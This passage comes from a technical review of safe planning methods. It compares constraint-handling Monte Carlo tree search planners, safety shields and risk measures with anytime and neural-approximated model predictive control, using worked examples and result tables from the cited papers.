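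Kurečka and colleagues construct a case in which this omission makes CC-POMCP exceed its cost limit. The budget is 0.5, and the only action leads with equal probability to one of two states. The bad state always has a cost of 1. In the good state, the planner can earn more reward by accepting more cost. CC-POMCP keeps a budget of 0.5 in both states and uses all of it in the good one, so its expected cost is $0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1=0.75$. T-UCT assigns a budget of 1 to the bad state and 0 to the good one, which keeps the expected cost at 0.5.

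RAMCP can fail because its new budgets sometimes average more than the old one. In the Manhattan task described below, where costs are easy to underestimate, Kurečka and colleagues found that its budget often grew so large that the planner effectively had no limit. Even if each update raised the budget by only 5%, the increases would compound, taking it from 0.05 to more than 0.5 in 48 steps.

### What the soundness theorem covers

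Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the budget $\Delta$, then for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a number of simulations per decision that keeps T-UCT's expected cost at or below $\Delta+\varepsilon$. This guarantee is asymptotic, so the expected cost may still exceed $\Delta$ with any finite number of simulations. The theorem gives no formula for the number needed and no guarantee about reward.

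The proof requires the search to visit every possible history often enough for the observed frequencies to approach the true probabilities. A maze with four moves and 100 steps has about $10^{60}$ sequences of actions, but T-UCT ran only about 150 to 700 simulations per decision on the small mazes in the experiments. With so few simulations, the proof doesn't guarantee that the planner keeps to its budget, so only tests can show how well it does.

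### Tests in mazes and Manhattan

Kurečka and colleagues compared the three planners on three kinds of task, two of which are maze tasks called Avoid and SoftAvoid. In Avoid, a robot collects gold and may slide sideways when it moves. A trap destroys the robot with a set probability, at a cost of 1. In SoftAvoid, a trap always has a small cost, but the robot continues. The small mazes have 36 tiles and 5 pieces of gold, and the large ones have 625 tiles and 50 pieces.

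In the Manhattan task, a vehicle drives among 250 junctions, with random travel times based on real traffic data. Maintenance requests arrive from eight locations, and the planner can accept or refuse them. It earns a reward of 1 for each accepted request it reaches and incurs a cost of 0.1 if it arrives late.

The experiments used 1,144 configurations of the small mazes, 2,304 of the large mazes and 600 of Manhattan, with 300 runs of each configuration. The time limit per decision was 5, 10 or 25 milliseconds in small mazes, 10, 25 or 50 in large ones, and 100, 200 or 500 in Manhattan, where the simulator was slower.

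The table shows the share of configurations in which each planner kept to its budget under the longest time limit. The first figure in each cell is the share whose average cost over 300 runs was within budget. The second is the share that passed a more lenient test, which requires statistical evidence that the true expected cost is at most 0.05 above the budget.

| Task | T-UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
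|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid, small | 78% / 87% | 59% / 64% | 69% / 79% |
| SoftAvoid, small | 96% / 99% | 92% / 97% | 70% / 90% |
| Avoid, large | 76% / 94% | 77% / 94% | 40% / 59% |
| SoftAvoid, large | 81% / 100% | 91% / 100% | 52% / 67% |
| Manhattan | 75% / 100% | 94% / 100% | 25% / 45% |

A planner whose expected cost equals its budget will exceed that budget in about half of such samples by chance, so the strict test favours planners whose expected cost is below the budget. The lenient test can pass planners whose expected cost is above it. In Avoid, where the expected cost is the probability of losing the robot, a planner with a budget of 0.15 could lose 16% of its robots and still pass.

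Increasing T-UCT's time from 10 to 50 milliseconds raised its strict rate from 49% to 76% on the large Avoid mazes. On the large SoftAvoid mazes, the strict rate fell from 86% to 81%, although the lenient rate stayed at 100%.

RAMCP kept to a budget of zero about as often as the other planners, but its results worsened quickly when the budget allowed some cost. Kurečka and colleagues explain that it can detect whether a cost is positive but does not estimate its size accurately. Too little computing time doesn't explain the poor results, since RAMCP often overran its limit, taking about 58 milliseconds per decision on small Avoid mazes instead of 25.

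Kurečka and colleagues compared the rewards of T-UCT and RAMCP only where both passed the lenient test. T-UCT usually earned about as much as RAMCP, and clearly more on the large SoftAvoid mazes. RAMCP failed that test in 55% of the Manhattan configurations, so the comparison leaves out most of them.

CC-POMCP had the best strict rate in Manhattan, but it stayed safe by refusing almost all the maintenance requests. T-UCT earned up to ten times as much reward and passed the lenient test in every configuration. Kurečka and colleagues say CC-POMCP's rewards were low mainly because its Lagrange multiplier converges slowly. In Manhattan, even with the longest time limit, it had only about 350 simulations per decision to find the right value.

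## Excluding unsafe actions and limiting failure probability in tree search

T-UCT, CC-POMCP and RAMCP all allow some crashes as long as the average cost stays within the budget. If no crash is acceptable, the designer has to exclude dangerous actions from the search. The strictest method is a shield, a rule that removes every action after which the planner can no longer guarantee safety. A shield needs a model that includes every possible outcome. Without such a model, the planner has to estimate how likely failure is, and an ordinary tree search runs too few simulations to detect rare failures.

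### Computing a shield

Removing only the actions that cause an immediate crash is not enough, because a car that has not yet hit a wall may already be unable to stop in time.

The designer therefore works backwards from the crash, starting with every state in which the car has not hit the wall and removing each state from which no action is certain to keep the car in the set. Each removal can make other states unsafe, so the calculation repeats until nothing changes. Suppose the car can either brake fully or coast for one second at a time. At 6 m/s, the first pass removes all distances below 5 m, because the car covers 5 m in the next second even under full braking. The second pass removes distances below 8 m, and the third removes those below 9 m. Further passes change nothing, because 9 m is the stopping distance from 6 m/s.

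The same procedure works for any model with finitely many states and actions. If outcomes are random, an action is allowed only if every outcome with a positive probability lies in the safe set. The size of the probability makes no difference, so a one-in-a-million chance of a wet road restricts the car as much as a one-in-twenty chance.

For a continuous system, the designer can bound the set of states that an action might lead to and check the whole set. If a car is 50 m from a wall, moving at 13 m/s, and its brakes deliver between 1.8 and 2 m/s², then after one second of full braking it will be at least 37.9 m from the wall and moving at no more than 11.2 m/s. At the weakest braking it would then need 34.8 m to stop, so the shield allows the action.

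A shield also improves the search's value estimates when it applies during rollouts. Unshielded random rollouts for the car at 14 m/s nearly always crash, but the shield removes the coasting action at every step, so every rollout stops in time.

### When the shield removes every action

Every state in the safe set has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. If the search finds a simulated state with no allowed action, it can remove the action that led there. But the planner may also find no allowed action in the real system's current state, either because the system started outside the safe set, like a car at 15 m/s with 50 m to go, or because the model is wrong.

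Suppose the shield was designed for dry roads, but the car starts braking at 13 m/s on a wet road, where it can decelerate at only 1.5 m/s². After three seconds it is 17.75 m from the wall and moving at 8.5 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 18.06 m even on a dry road, so the shield removes both braking and coasting. The car will hit the wall at 4.4 m/s if it keeps braking, and at 6.7 m/s if it coasts for one second first. Choosing between them at random could make the crash worse, so the planner needs a rule for when the shield removes every action, such as taking the action with the lowest estimated risk or handing over to a backup controller.

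### Shielding a robot that is unsure of its position

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, tested shields on simulated robots with noisy sensors. Such a robot does not know exactly which state it is in, so the shield works with the set of states it might be in. The shield must keep the robot out of unsafe states and ensure that it reaches its goal with probability 1. Without the second requirement, a robot could meet the safety requirement by never moving.

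In one example, the robot moves one square with probability 0.8 and slides a second square with probability 0.2. It is in either column 2 or column 3 of a grid, and there is an obstacle in column 5 of the same row. If it moves east from column 3, it may slide into the obstacle, so the shield removes that action even if the robot is probably in column 2.

The planner was POMCP, a version of MCTS that represents the robot's uncertain state by a large sample of possible states. Sheng and colleagues applied the shield either to the robot's next action only or at every node of the tree. They ran each planner ten times on nine models, with 40,000 simulations per decision. Without a shield, the average number of unsafe states per run ranged from 0.5 to 192.1, depending on the model. With a shield, the average was zero in every case where they could compute the shield.

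Computing a shield for the whole model exceeded the one-hour limit on three of the nine models. Sheng and colleagues therefore also divided each model into smaller parts, such as the rooms of a building, and computed a safe set for each part. This worked on all nine models, including one with 1.2 million states, but it can reject safe states. In one of their examples, the only safe route from a square leads back through the next room, so the room-by-room calculation misses the route and rejects the square.

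The table shows the average return on the largest model of each kind, using shields computed in parts:

| Task | Unsafe states per run, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, next action shielded | Return, every node shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 1.9 | 974.0 | 939.3 | 964.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles with limited fuel | 192.1 | −199.0 | −248.4 | 933.6 |
| Collecting rocks, some dangerous | 1.9 | 1,008.0 | −119.0 | 540.4 |

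Shielding every node usually gave a higher return than shielding only the next action. In the latter case, the search still estimates values from simulations that include forbidden actions later, so it may choose a first step whose estimated value depends on them.

There are too few test runs to establish a very low failure rate, so the case for these shields rests on how they are constructed. Even 90 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3.3%, at 95% confidence. The shield checks only the states in POMCP's sample, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sample can miss unsafe states if it is not large enough. A state with a probability of one in 10,000 is missing from a sample of 10,000 about 37% of the time. The version that checks every node has a similar weakness, because it removes an action only after a simulation has produced an unsafe outcome. In these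 tests a robot slid in one move out of five, so 40,000 simulations were very likely to include the dangerous slides.

If no suitable finite model exists, experts can write the shield as a set of rules. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* quotes a rule under which a robot usually moves fast only if there is less than a 7% probability that its part of the aisle is cluttered. The expert writes the form of the rule, and a program fits the 7% threshold to records of earlier runs. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) reports that a shield based on expert rules significantly improved POMCP's performance in two test domains. Such a shield blocks actions that the experts did not expect, and these may not be the dangerous ones.

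### Why simulations miss rare failures

Suppose an action causes a crash 1% of the time. The probability that 50 simulations of it include no crash is

$$0.99^{50}\approx0.61 .$$

In most searches the action therefore looks perfectly safe. If one simulation crashes, the estimated risk is 2%, twice the true value. The planner needs 299 simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing a crash, and 2,995 if the true risk is 0.1%. Even a search with 10,000 simulations may run only 50 of them through a node several decisions ahead.

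Choosing between actions makes the problem worse. If ten actions each have a 1% crash risk and the planner simulates each one 50 times, about six of them will show no crashes. A planner that accepts only actions with no observed crashes therefore has an over 99.9% chance of finding at least one, although all ten are equally risky.

### C-MCTS: a critic trained before deployment

One way to detect rare failures is to run most of the simulations before the planner goes into use. *C-MCTS* trains a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of an action, on data from a detailed simulator. This simulator is too slow to use during planning but can include rare events. The algorithm varies the weight on cost while collecting data, so the critic learns from both cautious and risky behaviour, including cases close to the limit. A crash in one state can also raise the predicted cost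 of similar states.

During planning, the search uses a faster, less accurate model. When it reaches a leaf state $s_t$ after $t$ steps, it removes action $a$ if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,\hat Q_C(s_t,a)>\Delta .$$

The sum is the cost already incurred along the path, $\hat Q_C$ is the critic's prediction of the remaining cost, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Delta$ is the budget. The constraint limits expected cost, but the search applies it to each branch separately. In the two-route example, a search with a perfect critic would therefore remove the fast route, and the car would earn 6, while the best random mixture earns 7.5.

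The critic is an ensemble of networks. If the standard deviation of their predictions is above a threshold $\sigma_{\max}$, the search does not use their average and keeps the action. Suppose the budget is 1, the path has had no cost so far, and five networks predict costs of 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 for an action. Their average is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 0.37. With $\sigma_{\max}=0.5$ the search removes the action, but with $\sigma_{\max}=0.1$ it keeps it, even though no network predicts a cost below the budget.

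Disagreement therefore makes this search more permissive, whereas it makes planners that subtract a penalty for disagreement more cautious. In a test on Rocksample, the Mars rover task, C-MCTS exceeded its cost limit with $\sigma_{\max}=0.1$ and stayed within it with $\sigma_{\max}=0.5$. The lower threshold was less strict because it made the search ignore most of the critic's predictions of unsafe actions. Removing every action on which the critics disagree would be more cautious but could leave the planner with no actions in unfamiliar states.

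In the main Rocksample tests, each sensor reading had a cost of 1, and the rover's total discounted cost had to average at most 1. C-MCTS met this limit on average and exceeded it in fewer individual runs than CC-POMCP. On the smallest of three grids, C-MCTS earned a reward of 13.93 with 1,024 simulations per decision, while CC-POMCP earned 13.72 with about a million. On the largest, C-MCTS earned 7.14 and CC-POMCP earned 5.26 with the same simulation counts. These counts don't reflect the time needed to train the critic and to run it at each expansion.

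C-MCTS can also tolerate a poor planning model if the training simulator is better. It had no violations in a grid world where wind pushed the agent down with probability 0.3, even though the planning model had no wind and the training simulator used a probability of 0.25. But when the training simulator greatly overestimated the accuracy of the rover's sensor, the critic relied too heavily on the readings and the rover violated its limit more often.

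*C-MCTS* sketches a proof that training eventually produces a policy that meets the limit in the detailed simulator. If the critic underestimates an action's cost, the search will try that action, the simulator will record the true cost, and the next critic will learn from it. The argument assumes that retraining corrects each error without causing a new one elsewhere, which is not guaranteed with neural networks. It also gives no bound for a finite amount of training or for the real system.

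### ConstrainedZero: a learned failure probability

*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) limits the probability of failure instead of the expected cost. Its planner works much like AlphaZero, but the network has a third output, which estimates the probability that the rest of the run will fail. The training label for this output at each step of a simulated run is 1 if the run fails at that step or later, and 0 otherwise.

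If $p_0$ is the probability of failing now and $p'$ is the network's estimate for the rest of the run, the search combines them as

$$p=p_0+\delta\,(1-p_0)\,p' .$$

With $p_0=0.01$, $p'=0.04$ and $\delta=1$, $p$ is 0.0496. A $\delta$ below 1 gives later failures less weight, so $p$ is lower than the full failure probability. For each action, the search stores $F$, the average of $p$ over all simulations that passed through that action. During selection, it considers only actions whose $F$ is at or below a threshold and picks the one with the best AlphaZero score.

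A fixed threshold can exclude every action. The average $F$ includes simulations in which the search tried a bad action later on, so even a safe first action can appear too risky. Moss and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold at each node by adaptive conformal inference, a method that updates a threshold after each new observation. If $\Delta_0$ is the target failure probability and $\eta$ the step size, the rule is

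$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta+\eta\,(e-\Delta_0),\qquad e=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }F>\Delta,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\Delta_0=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$, the threshold rises by 0.099 when an estimate exceeds it and falls by 0.001 when one does not. Adding up $n$ updates, from $\Delta_{\text{start}}$ to $\Delta_{\text{end}}$, gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i=\Delta_0+\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}-\Delta_{\text{start}}}{\eta\,n} .$$

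The threshold stays bounded, so the last term shrinks to zero and the estimates exceed the threshold in 1% of updates. This does not mean that 1% of runs fail. If every action has an estimated failure probability of 0.3, the threshold settles near 0.3 and the planner takes an action with that risk.

The full algorithm also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest $F$ at the node, so at least one action is always available. It selects actions using the higher of this threshold and the target, so the adjustment can loosen the limit but not tighten it beyond the target.

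Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated problems. In the first, a robot had to find a location with poor sensors and stop there. In the second, an aircraft had to avoid another one, and in the third, a planner had to store carbon dioxide underground without a leak. Each cell shows the share of 100 runs that failed, followed by the average return:

| Problem | Target | Full method | Fixed threshold | Trained policy, no search |
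|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a location | 1% | 1% / 13.07 | 66% / 27.47 | 1% / 12.88 |
| Avoiding an aircraft | 1% | 0% / −0.74 | 3% / −1.00 | 0% / −0.86 |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 5% | 5% / 2.62 | 69% / 6.18 | 6% / 2.45 |

A fixed threshold led to more failures than one that can only be looser, probably because the planner multiplies the score of an excluded action by zero. When the fixed threshold excludes every action, all the scores are zero and the search has no basis for preferring one action over another.

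The last column shows that training accounts for most of the safety. The network's policy met the target on two problems without search, and search raised its return only slightly. Search without the trained network failed in 32% of the aircraft runs and all of the carbon dioxide runs.

The failure rates come from small samples. One failure in 100 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, so the tests can't confirm a target of 1%. Moss and colleagues warn that the planner may deviate from its target because it relies on approximations.

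### Limiting the cost of the worst runs

A limit on failure probability treats a scrape and a high-speed crash alike. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, instead limit CVaR, the average cost of the worst runs. Their CVaR-MCTS uses a price on risk, much as CC-POMCP uses a price on expected cost. With one constraint, it selects the action with the highest value of

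$$Q(s,a)+\beta_R\,b(s,a)-\lambda\Big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a)+\beta_C\,b(s,a)-B\Big),\qquad b(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{1+N(s,a)}} .$$

$N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ are visit counts, $B$ is the remaining risk budget, and $\beta_R$ and $\beta_C$ scale the two exploration terms. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the estimated CVaR is over the budget and falls when it is under.

CVaR is hard to estimate from a few simulations. In 50 simulations, the worst 10% are only five runs. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a crash with cost 10, and no cost otherwise. The true CVaR for the worst 10% is 1, but there is a 0.61 probability that none of the 50 simulations contains a crash, in which case the estimate is 0.

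Zhang and colleagues give a bound on the number of visits needed. Suppose that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, that the estimated CVaR is within the limit, and that the search has visited every internal node at least $N$ times. If $q$ is the share of worst runs and $K$ the number of constraints, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, as long as

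$$N\ge\frac{4}{q^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

For one constraint on the worst 10% of runs, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 148,000 visits per node. For the worst 5%, it is about 590,000. A tree with no randomness and ten decisions, each between two actions, has 512 nodes at its last decision. Visiting each of those nodes 148,000 times would take about 76 million simulations.

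The selection rule may also fail to provide these visits. The two exploration terms combine to $(\beta_R-\lambda\beta_C)\,b(s,a)$, which is negative when $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta_R/\beta_C$. The search then avoids actions it has rarely tried. The claim that the average reward approaches that of the best policy within the limit also has a problem in its proof, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. In its usual form, this inequality requires independent samples, but results within a tree depend on one another, as Shah and colleagues pointed out for UCT.

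A second algorithm, W-MCTS, adds a margin for model error that shrinks as $\varepsilon_0/\sqrt{N(s)}$. If the estimated CVaR plus this margin is within the limit, the stated probability that the true CVaR is too is at least

$$1-\frac{2}{T^2}-2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of simulations. With $\varepsilon_0=0.5$ this is negative, so it guarantees nothing. To reach 95%, the designer needs $\varepsilon_0$ to be at least 1.36, however long the search runs. Zhang and colleagues write that the algorithm needs to know $\varepsilon_0$ but that they did not use this information in their experiments.

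In four driving simulations, both algorithms had lower costs and higher rewards than plain MCTS and the other planners tested. On the motorway, the CVaR for the worst 10% of runs was 0.236 for W-MCTS, 0.298 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.695 for plain MCTS. The limit was 4 over twenty steps, or 0.2 per step. If the reported values are totals, even plain MCTS was well within the limit, and if they are averages per step, none of the planners met it. The results therefore support the ranking of the planners but not the claim that the limit caused the improvement.

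### Entropic risk changes the objective

The worst 10% of all runs are not the same as the worst 10% of runs from each later state, so a tree cannot compute CVaR at a node simply from the CVaRs of the nodes below it. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* avoids this difficulty with a measure that does combine from node to node. For a total cost $Z$ it minimises

$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta Z}\big] .$$

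As $\beta$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, while larger values give expensive outcomes more weight.

Entropic risk does not limit the probability of failure. Suppose a short cut leads to a crash with a cost of 10 in one run out of twenty and has no cost otherwise. With $\beta=1$, its entropic risk is about 7.0. The planner therefore avoids the short cut if a detour always costs 1 but takes it if the detour always costs 8, although the short cut's crash probability is 5% in both cases. No setting of $\beta$ keeps the crash probability at or below 1% in every situation.

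The convergence theorem covers problems with discrete states and actions, bounded costs and a fixed number of steps. The search's estimate approaches the lowest achievable entropic risk, but the number of simulations needed can grow steeply with $\beta$. In a test where a robot packed groceries, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 25 reduced crushed or spilled items from 40 to 7 over 500 episodes. The same change reduced them from 40 to 5 with an adapted version of an older algorithm, so the benefit came from the risk measure, not the new search method.

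### Constraints and guarantees by method

| Method | Kind of constraint | Where it acts in the search | What the designer needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed shield | No unsafe state at any step | Removes actions at the root or at every node | A model with every possible outcome, or a bound on reachable states | No failures, if the model is right and the planner checks every state the system might be in |
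| Expert rules | Only actions that experts expect | Blocks the next action | Rules and records of earlier runs | None for safety |
| C-MCTS | Expected total cost | Removes actions when it expands a leaf | A detailed simulator for training | A proof sketch that training eventually meets the limit in that simulator |
| ConstrainedZero | Failure probability | Restricts selection and the final choice | A simulator that reports failures | None for the real failure rate |
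| CVaR-MCTS | Average cost of the worst runs | Subtracts a price for risk during selection | Bounded costs and very many simulations | The limit holds within a tolerance, with a chosen probability, after enough visits to every node |
| W-MCTS | The same, with a margin for model error | The same | Also a value for the model error, $\varepsilon_0$ | The limit holds with a probability that depends on $\varepsilon_0$ |
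| Entropic-risk search | None, since risk is part of the objective | Changes the value of every node | Discrete states and actions, and bounded costs | Convergence to the lowest entropic risk, with no limit on failures |

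## What each planner guarantees when computing time runs out

A planner for a moving car has to act at fixed times, whether or not it has finished computing. When time runs out, it might guarantee that it returns some action, that the action is safe, or that the action is close to the best available. If the car is moving at 13 m/s, 50 m from the wall, coasting for a second is an action, but it makes a crash certain. Full braking is safe but loses more speed than necessary. Braking at 0.8 m/s² is safe and loses little speed. An MPC planner with an exact model can guarantee a safe action without any new computing if it keeps its previous plan. MCTS returns an action after any number of simulations, but it usually can't guarantee that the action is safe or close to the best.

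### Why an unfinished solution can break the constraints

Some solvers satisfy the constraints only when they finish. A dual method, for instance, adjusts the multipliers and calculates the inputs from them. Suppose it solves the earlier problem of minimising $(u-3)^2$ with $u\le1$, starting with a multiplier of 0 and raising it at each iteration by the amount by which $u$ exceeds the limit. The first four multipliers are 0, 2, 3 and 3.5, which give inputs of 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. The input approaches 1 but stays above it at every iteration, so it breaks the limit whenever the solver is stopped.

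According to *A Convex Feasibility Approach to Anytime Model Predictive Control* (Bemporad, Bernardini and Patrinos, 2015), some dual methods have good bounds on their worst-case computing time but can return infeasible plans if interrupted. Active-set and interior-point solvers can be very fast, but their worst-case time is hard to bound without being far too pessimistic.

If a solver can compute how far its answer may exceed the limits, the designer can tighten them in advance, as *Linear model predictive control based on approximate optimal control inputs* (2013) proposes. In the example, tightening the limit to 0.75 makes the solver's fifth answer 0.89, which is within the real limit of 1.

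An interior-point solver that starts inside the limits can stay inside them, but its first iterations may make the plan worse. Suppose it starts the same problem from a good guess, $u=0.99$, with a barrier weight of 1. The barrier pushes the input back towards 0.775, and the real cost rises from 4.04 to 4.95. The stability proof requires the cost to fall from one step to the next, so it no longer applies if the solver stops at this point.

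Zeilinger, Raimondo and colleagues (2013), in *On real-time robust model predictive control*, measured the effect of stopping the solver early on a simulated chain of six masses joined by springs. They ran standard MPC without disturbances, started the solver afresh at each step and stopped it after a fixed number of iterations. With five iterations, about 40% of the 100 starting states led to a broken constraint or a cost that failed to fall. Some starting states still failed with nine. From one starting state, a single iteration gave a safe result while two or three did not, so running a few more iterations can remove a guarantee.

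### The previous plan as a stored answer

If its model is exact, an MPC planner with a terminal set can store the shifted plan from the proof of recursive feasibility, so it has a feasible plan before its solver starts. Suppose the car's plan was to brake at 0.8 m/s² for one second and then fully for two. After the first second, the car is 37.4 m from the wall at 12.2 m/s, and the solver runs out of time. The stored plan is now full braking, which stops the car 0.19 m short of the wall. If the car instead repeated its last braking command for another second, it could no longer stop in time.

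Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings (1999), in *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)*, showed that the planner doesn't need optimal plans to reach its target either. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, restate the result with explicit conditions. Let $V(x,\mathbf u)$ be the cost of plan $\mathbf u$ from state $x$, and let $\tilde{\mathbf u}$ be the shifted plan at the next state $x^+$. The new plan $\mathbf u^+$ must be feasible and cost no more than the shifted one, so

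$$V(x^+,\mathbf u^+)\ \le\ V(x^+,\tilde{\mathbf u})\ \le\ V(x,\mathbf u)-\ell(x,u_0).$$

The second inequality is the one from the usual stability proof, with the cost of the plan in use replacing the optimal cost. It also limits how badly the system can perform. If the first plan has a cost of 100 and the best possible plan a cost of 60, the stage costs over the whole run add up to at most 100, even if the solver never improves the plan.

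Close to the target, the new plan must also cost no more than the terminal cost of the current state. Otherwise a system already at its target could follow an old plan that moves away and comes back. Pannocchia and colleagues point out that a version of sequential quadratic programming that keeps every iterate feasible can stop after any number of iterations and still return a plan that costs no more than the shifted plan.

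Storing the plan separately also helps when the solver works with simplified plans. To save computing time, designers often make the planner hold each input constant for several steps. A six-step plan then has the pattern $a,a,b,b,c,c$. Shifted by one step, it starts $a,b,b,c,c$, which no longer fits the pattern, so the solver can't use it and the planner loses recursive feasibility. In *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking*, Makarow, Rösmann and Bertram (2021) keep the shifted plan in a buffer outside the solver and apply it unless the solver finds a better one. In a second version, the solver adds a simplified correction to the stored plan, so it can improve the plan a little at each step.

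For linear systems, Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues (*A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers*) blend the shifted plan with the plan of any fast controller, even one that would not be stable on its own. If the constraints are convex, any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible.

### When a disturbance spoils the stored plan

Suppose a state follows $x^+=x+u$ and must stay at or below 1. From $x=0.6$, the plan is to add 0.2 twice and then stay at 1. A disturbance moves the next state to 0.85 instead of 0.8, so the next input in the stored plan would move the state to 1.05. An input of 0.15 would keep the state within the limit, but the planner has to find it before time runs out. Pannocchia and colleagues repair the stored plan by solving for a small correction, which also takes computing time.

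Zeilinger and colleagues use tube MPC to avoid the repair. The stored plan describes the nominal path, so it stays feasible when shifted, as long as disturbances stay within the assumed bound.

They also add a constraint that stops the interior-point solver from returning a plan that costs too much:

$$\text{cost of new plan}\ \le\ \text{cost of previous plan}-\tfrac12\,\epsilon\,\|x_{\text{previous}}\|_Q^2 .$$

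The last factor is the part of the stage cost that depends on the state, and $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. The planner evaluates the new plan's cost as if the disturbance had not occurred, so a disturbance such as a gust of wind can't make the constraint impossible to meet. The shifted plan would satisfy the constraint even with $\epsilon=1$. A smaller $\epsilon$ leaves the slack that an interior-point solver needs at its starting point.

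With this constraint in the optimization problem, the system can benefit from every solver iteration. The planner could instead run the solver without the constraint and fall back on the stored plan whenever the new plan's cost is too high. But a solver with time for only a few iterations would often produce such a plan, and the system would keep following old plans.

The resulting theorem guarantees that a linear system with bounded disturbances stays within its constraints and settles near the target for any time limit, including zero, even if the time limit changes from one step to the next. In simulations with three, six and nine masses, stopping after three iterations raised the total cost by about 3% or less. For six masses and a ten-step horizon, three iterations took less than 0.4 milliseconds on a desktop computer. *Real-time MPC*, an earlier conference paper by Zeilinger, Jones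 and colleagues, reported that five iterations took 2 milliseconds for a system with 12 state variables and 10 milliseconds for one with 30.

A change of target causes another problem because the stored plan ends near the old target. The 2013 method therefore plans towards an artificial target that the system can reach from its present state, and gradually moves that target towards the real one. In a test with three masses and a sudden change of target, applying the stored plans without any optimisation gave an objective value 16.6% worse than optimal control. Two iterations of optimisation reduced the gap to 15.6%, and five reduced it to 5.6% in less than 0.3 milliseconds. Without a stored plan, two iterations produced an input outside its limits almost immediately.

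### Anytime optimisation

Bemporad and colleagues separate progress towards the target from the quality of the plan. Let $f(x)$ be a function that is positive outside the target set and zero or negative inside it, and write $f(x)_+$ for its positive part. Each plan must end in the target set and satisfy

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} f(x_k)_+\ \le\ \varphi_{\text{previous}}-f(x_0)_+ ,$$

where $x_0$ is the present state and $\varphi_{\text{previous}}$ is the value of the same sum for the previous plan. Suppose the previous plan predicted values of 3, 2 and 1 before it reached the target set, so the sum was 6. The system is now at the state with the value 3, and the new sum may be at most 3. The shifted plan, with 2, 1 and 0, meets this exactly. Since the sum falls by $f(x_0)_+$ at each step and can't go below zero, the system must approach the target set. The cost function plays no part in the argument.

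The paper first states this constraint without the term $f(x_0)_+$, although the proof relies on the term and a later formula includes it. Without the term, a planner could plan to wait one step and then move, and make the same plan again at every step.

Bemporad and colleagues designed a solver that repeatedly checks whether a feasible plan exists below a given cost. If the best cost lies between 8 and 40, the solver first looks for a plan that costs less than 24. If it finds one, it stores that plan and searches for a lower-cost one. If it proves that none exists, 24 becomes a lower bound on the best cost. When time runs out, the planner has both its best plan so far and a limit on how much better the optimum could be, which few other methods here can provide.

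The tests used a linear system with two state variables, a six-step horizon and a new input every 0.2 seconds. The performance measure adds up the predicted costs of the plans chosen over eleven steps:

| Shape of target set | Time allowed per step | Total predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | No limit | 8.79 |
| Ellipse | 60 ms | 22.66 |
| Ellipse | 20 ms | 31.45 |
| Polygon | No limit | 9.01 |
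| Polygon | 10 ms | 23.45 |
| Polygon | 1 ms | 26.76 |

The system still converges under the tightest computing-time limits, but the objective value of its plans is about three times the minimum. The solver ran as interpreted MATLAB code, so compiled code should find better plans in the same time. The convergence theorem assumes an exact model, and an initial plan must already exist.

### Neural networks in place of the solver

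A designer can also do most of the computing in advance by training a neural network to imitate the MPC planner. In *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018), a network took 3 milliseconds to compute an input, while the solver took 0.71 seconds on average. However, even a close imitation can break a constraint, because the best plans often run right along the limits. *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) states that an unmodified approximation will generally fail to satisfy the constraints.

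Both papers treat the network's error as a disturbance and design the MPC planner with enough margin to tolerate it. The permitted error has to be one that a network can achieve. The 2018 paper calculated that one earlier robust method permitted an error of at most $10^{-41}$, far too small for any training procedure to reach. Both papers check the error statistically on sampled cases, which leaves some probability that the network will exceed the permitted error. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) also builds the error bound into the MPC design, but it gives conditions that ensure feasibility and stability before the controller goes into use. The paper tests the controller in simulation.

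*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) describes a controller that checks every plan as the system runs. A neural network proposes inputs for the whole horizon instead of only the next one. The controller simulates the proposal in the model and accepts it if it meets all the constraints and its objective value is no higher than the stored plan's. Otherwise it applies the stored plan. With an exact model and a feasible first plan, the system always meets its constraints, however poor the network is. In two simulated examples, this method was between ten and 10,000 times faster than solving the optimization problem at each step. The same networks violated constraints when used without the check.

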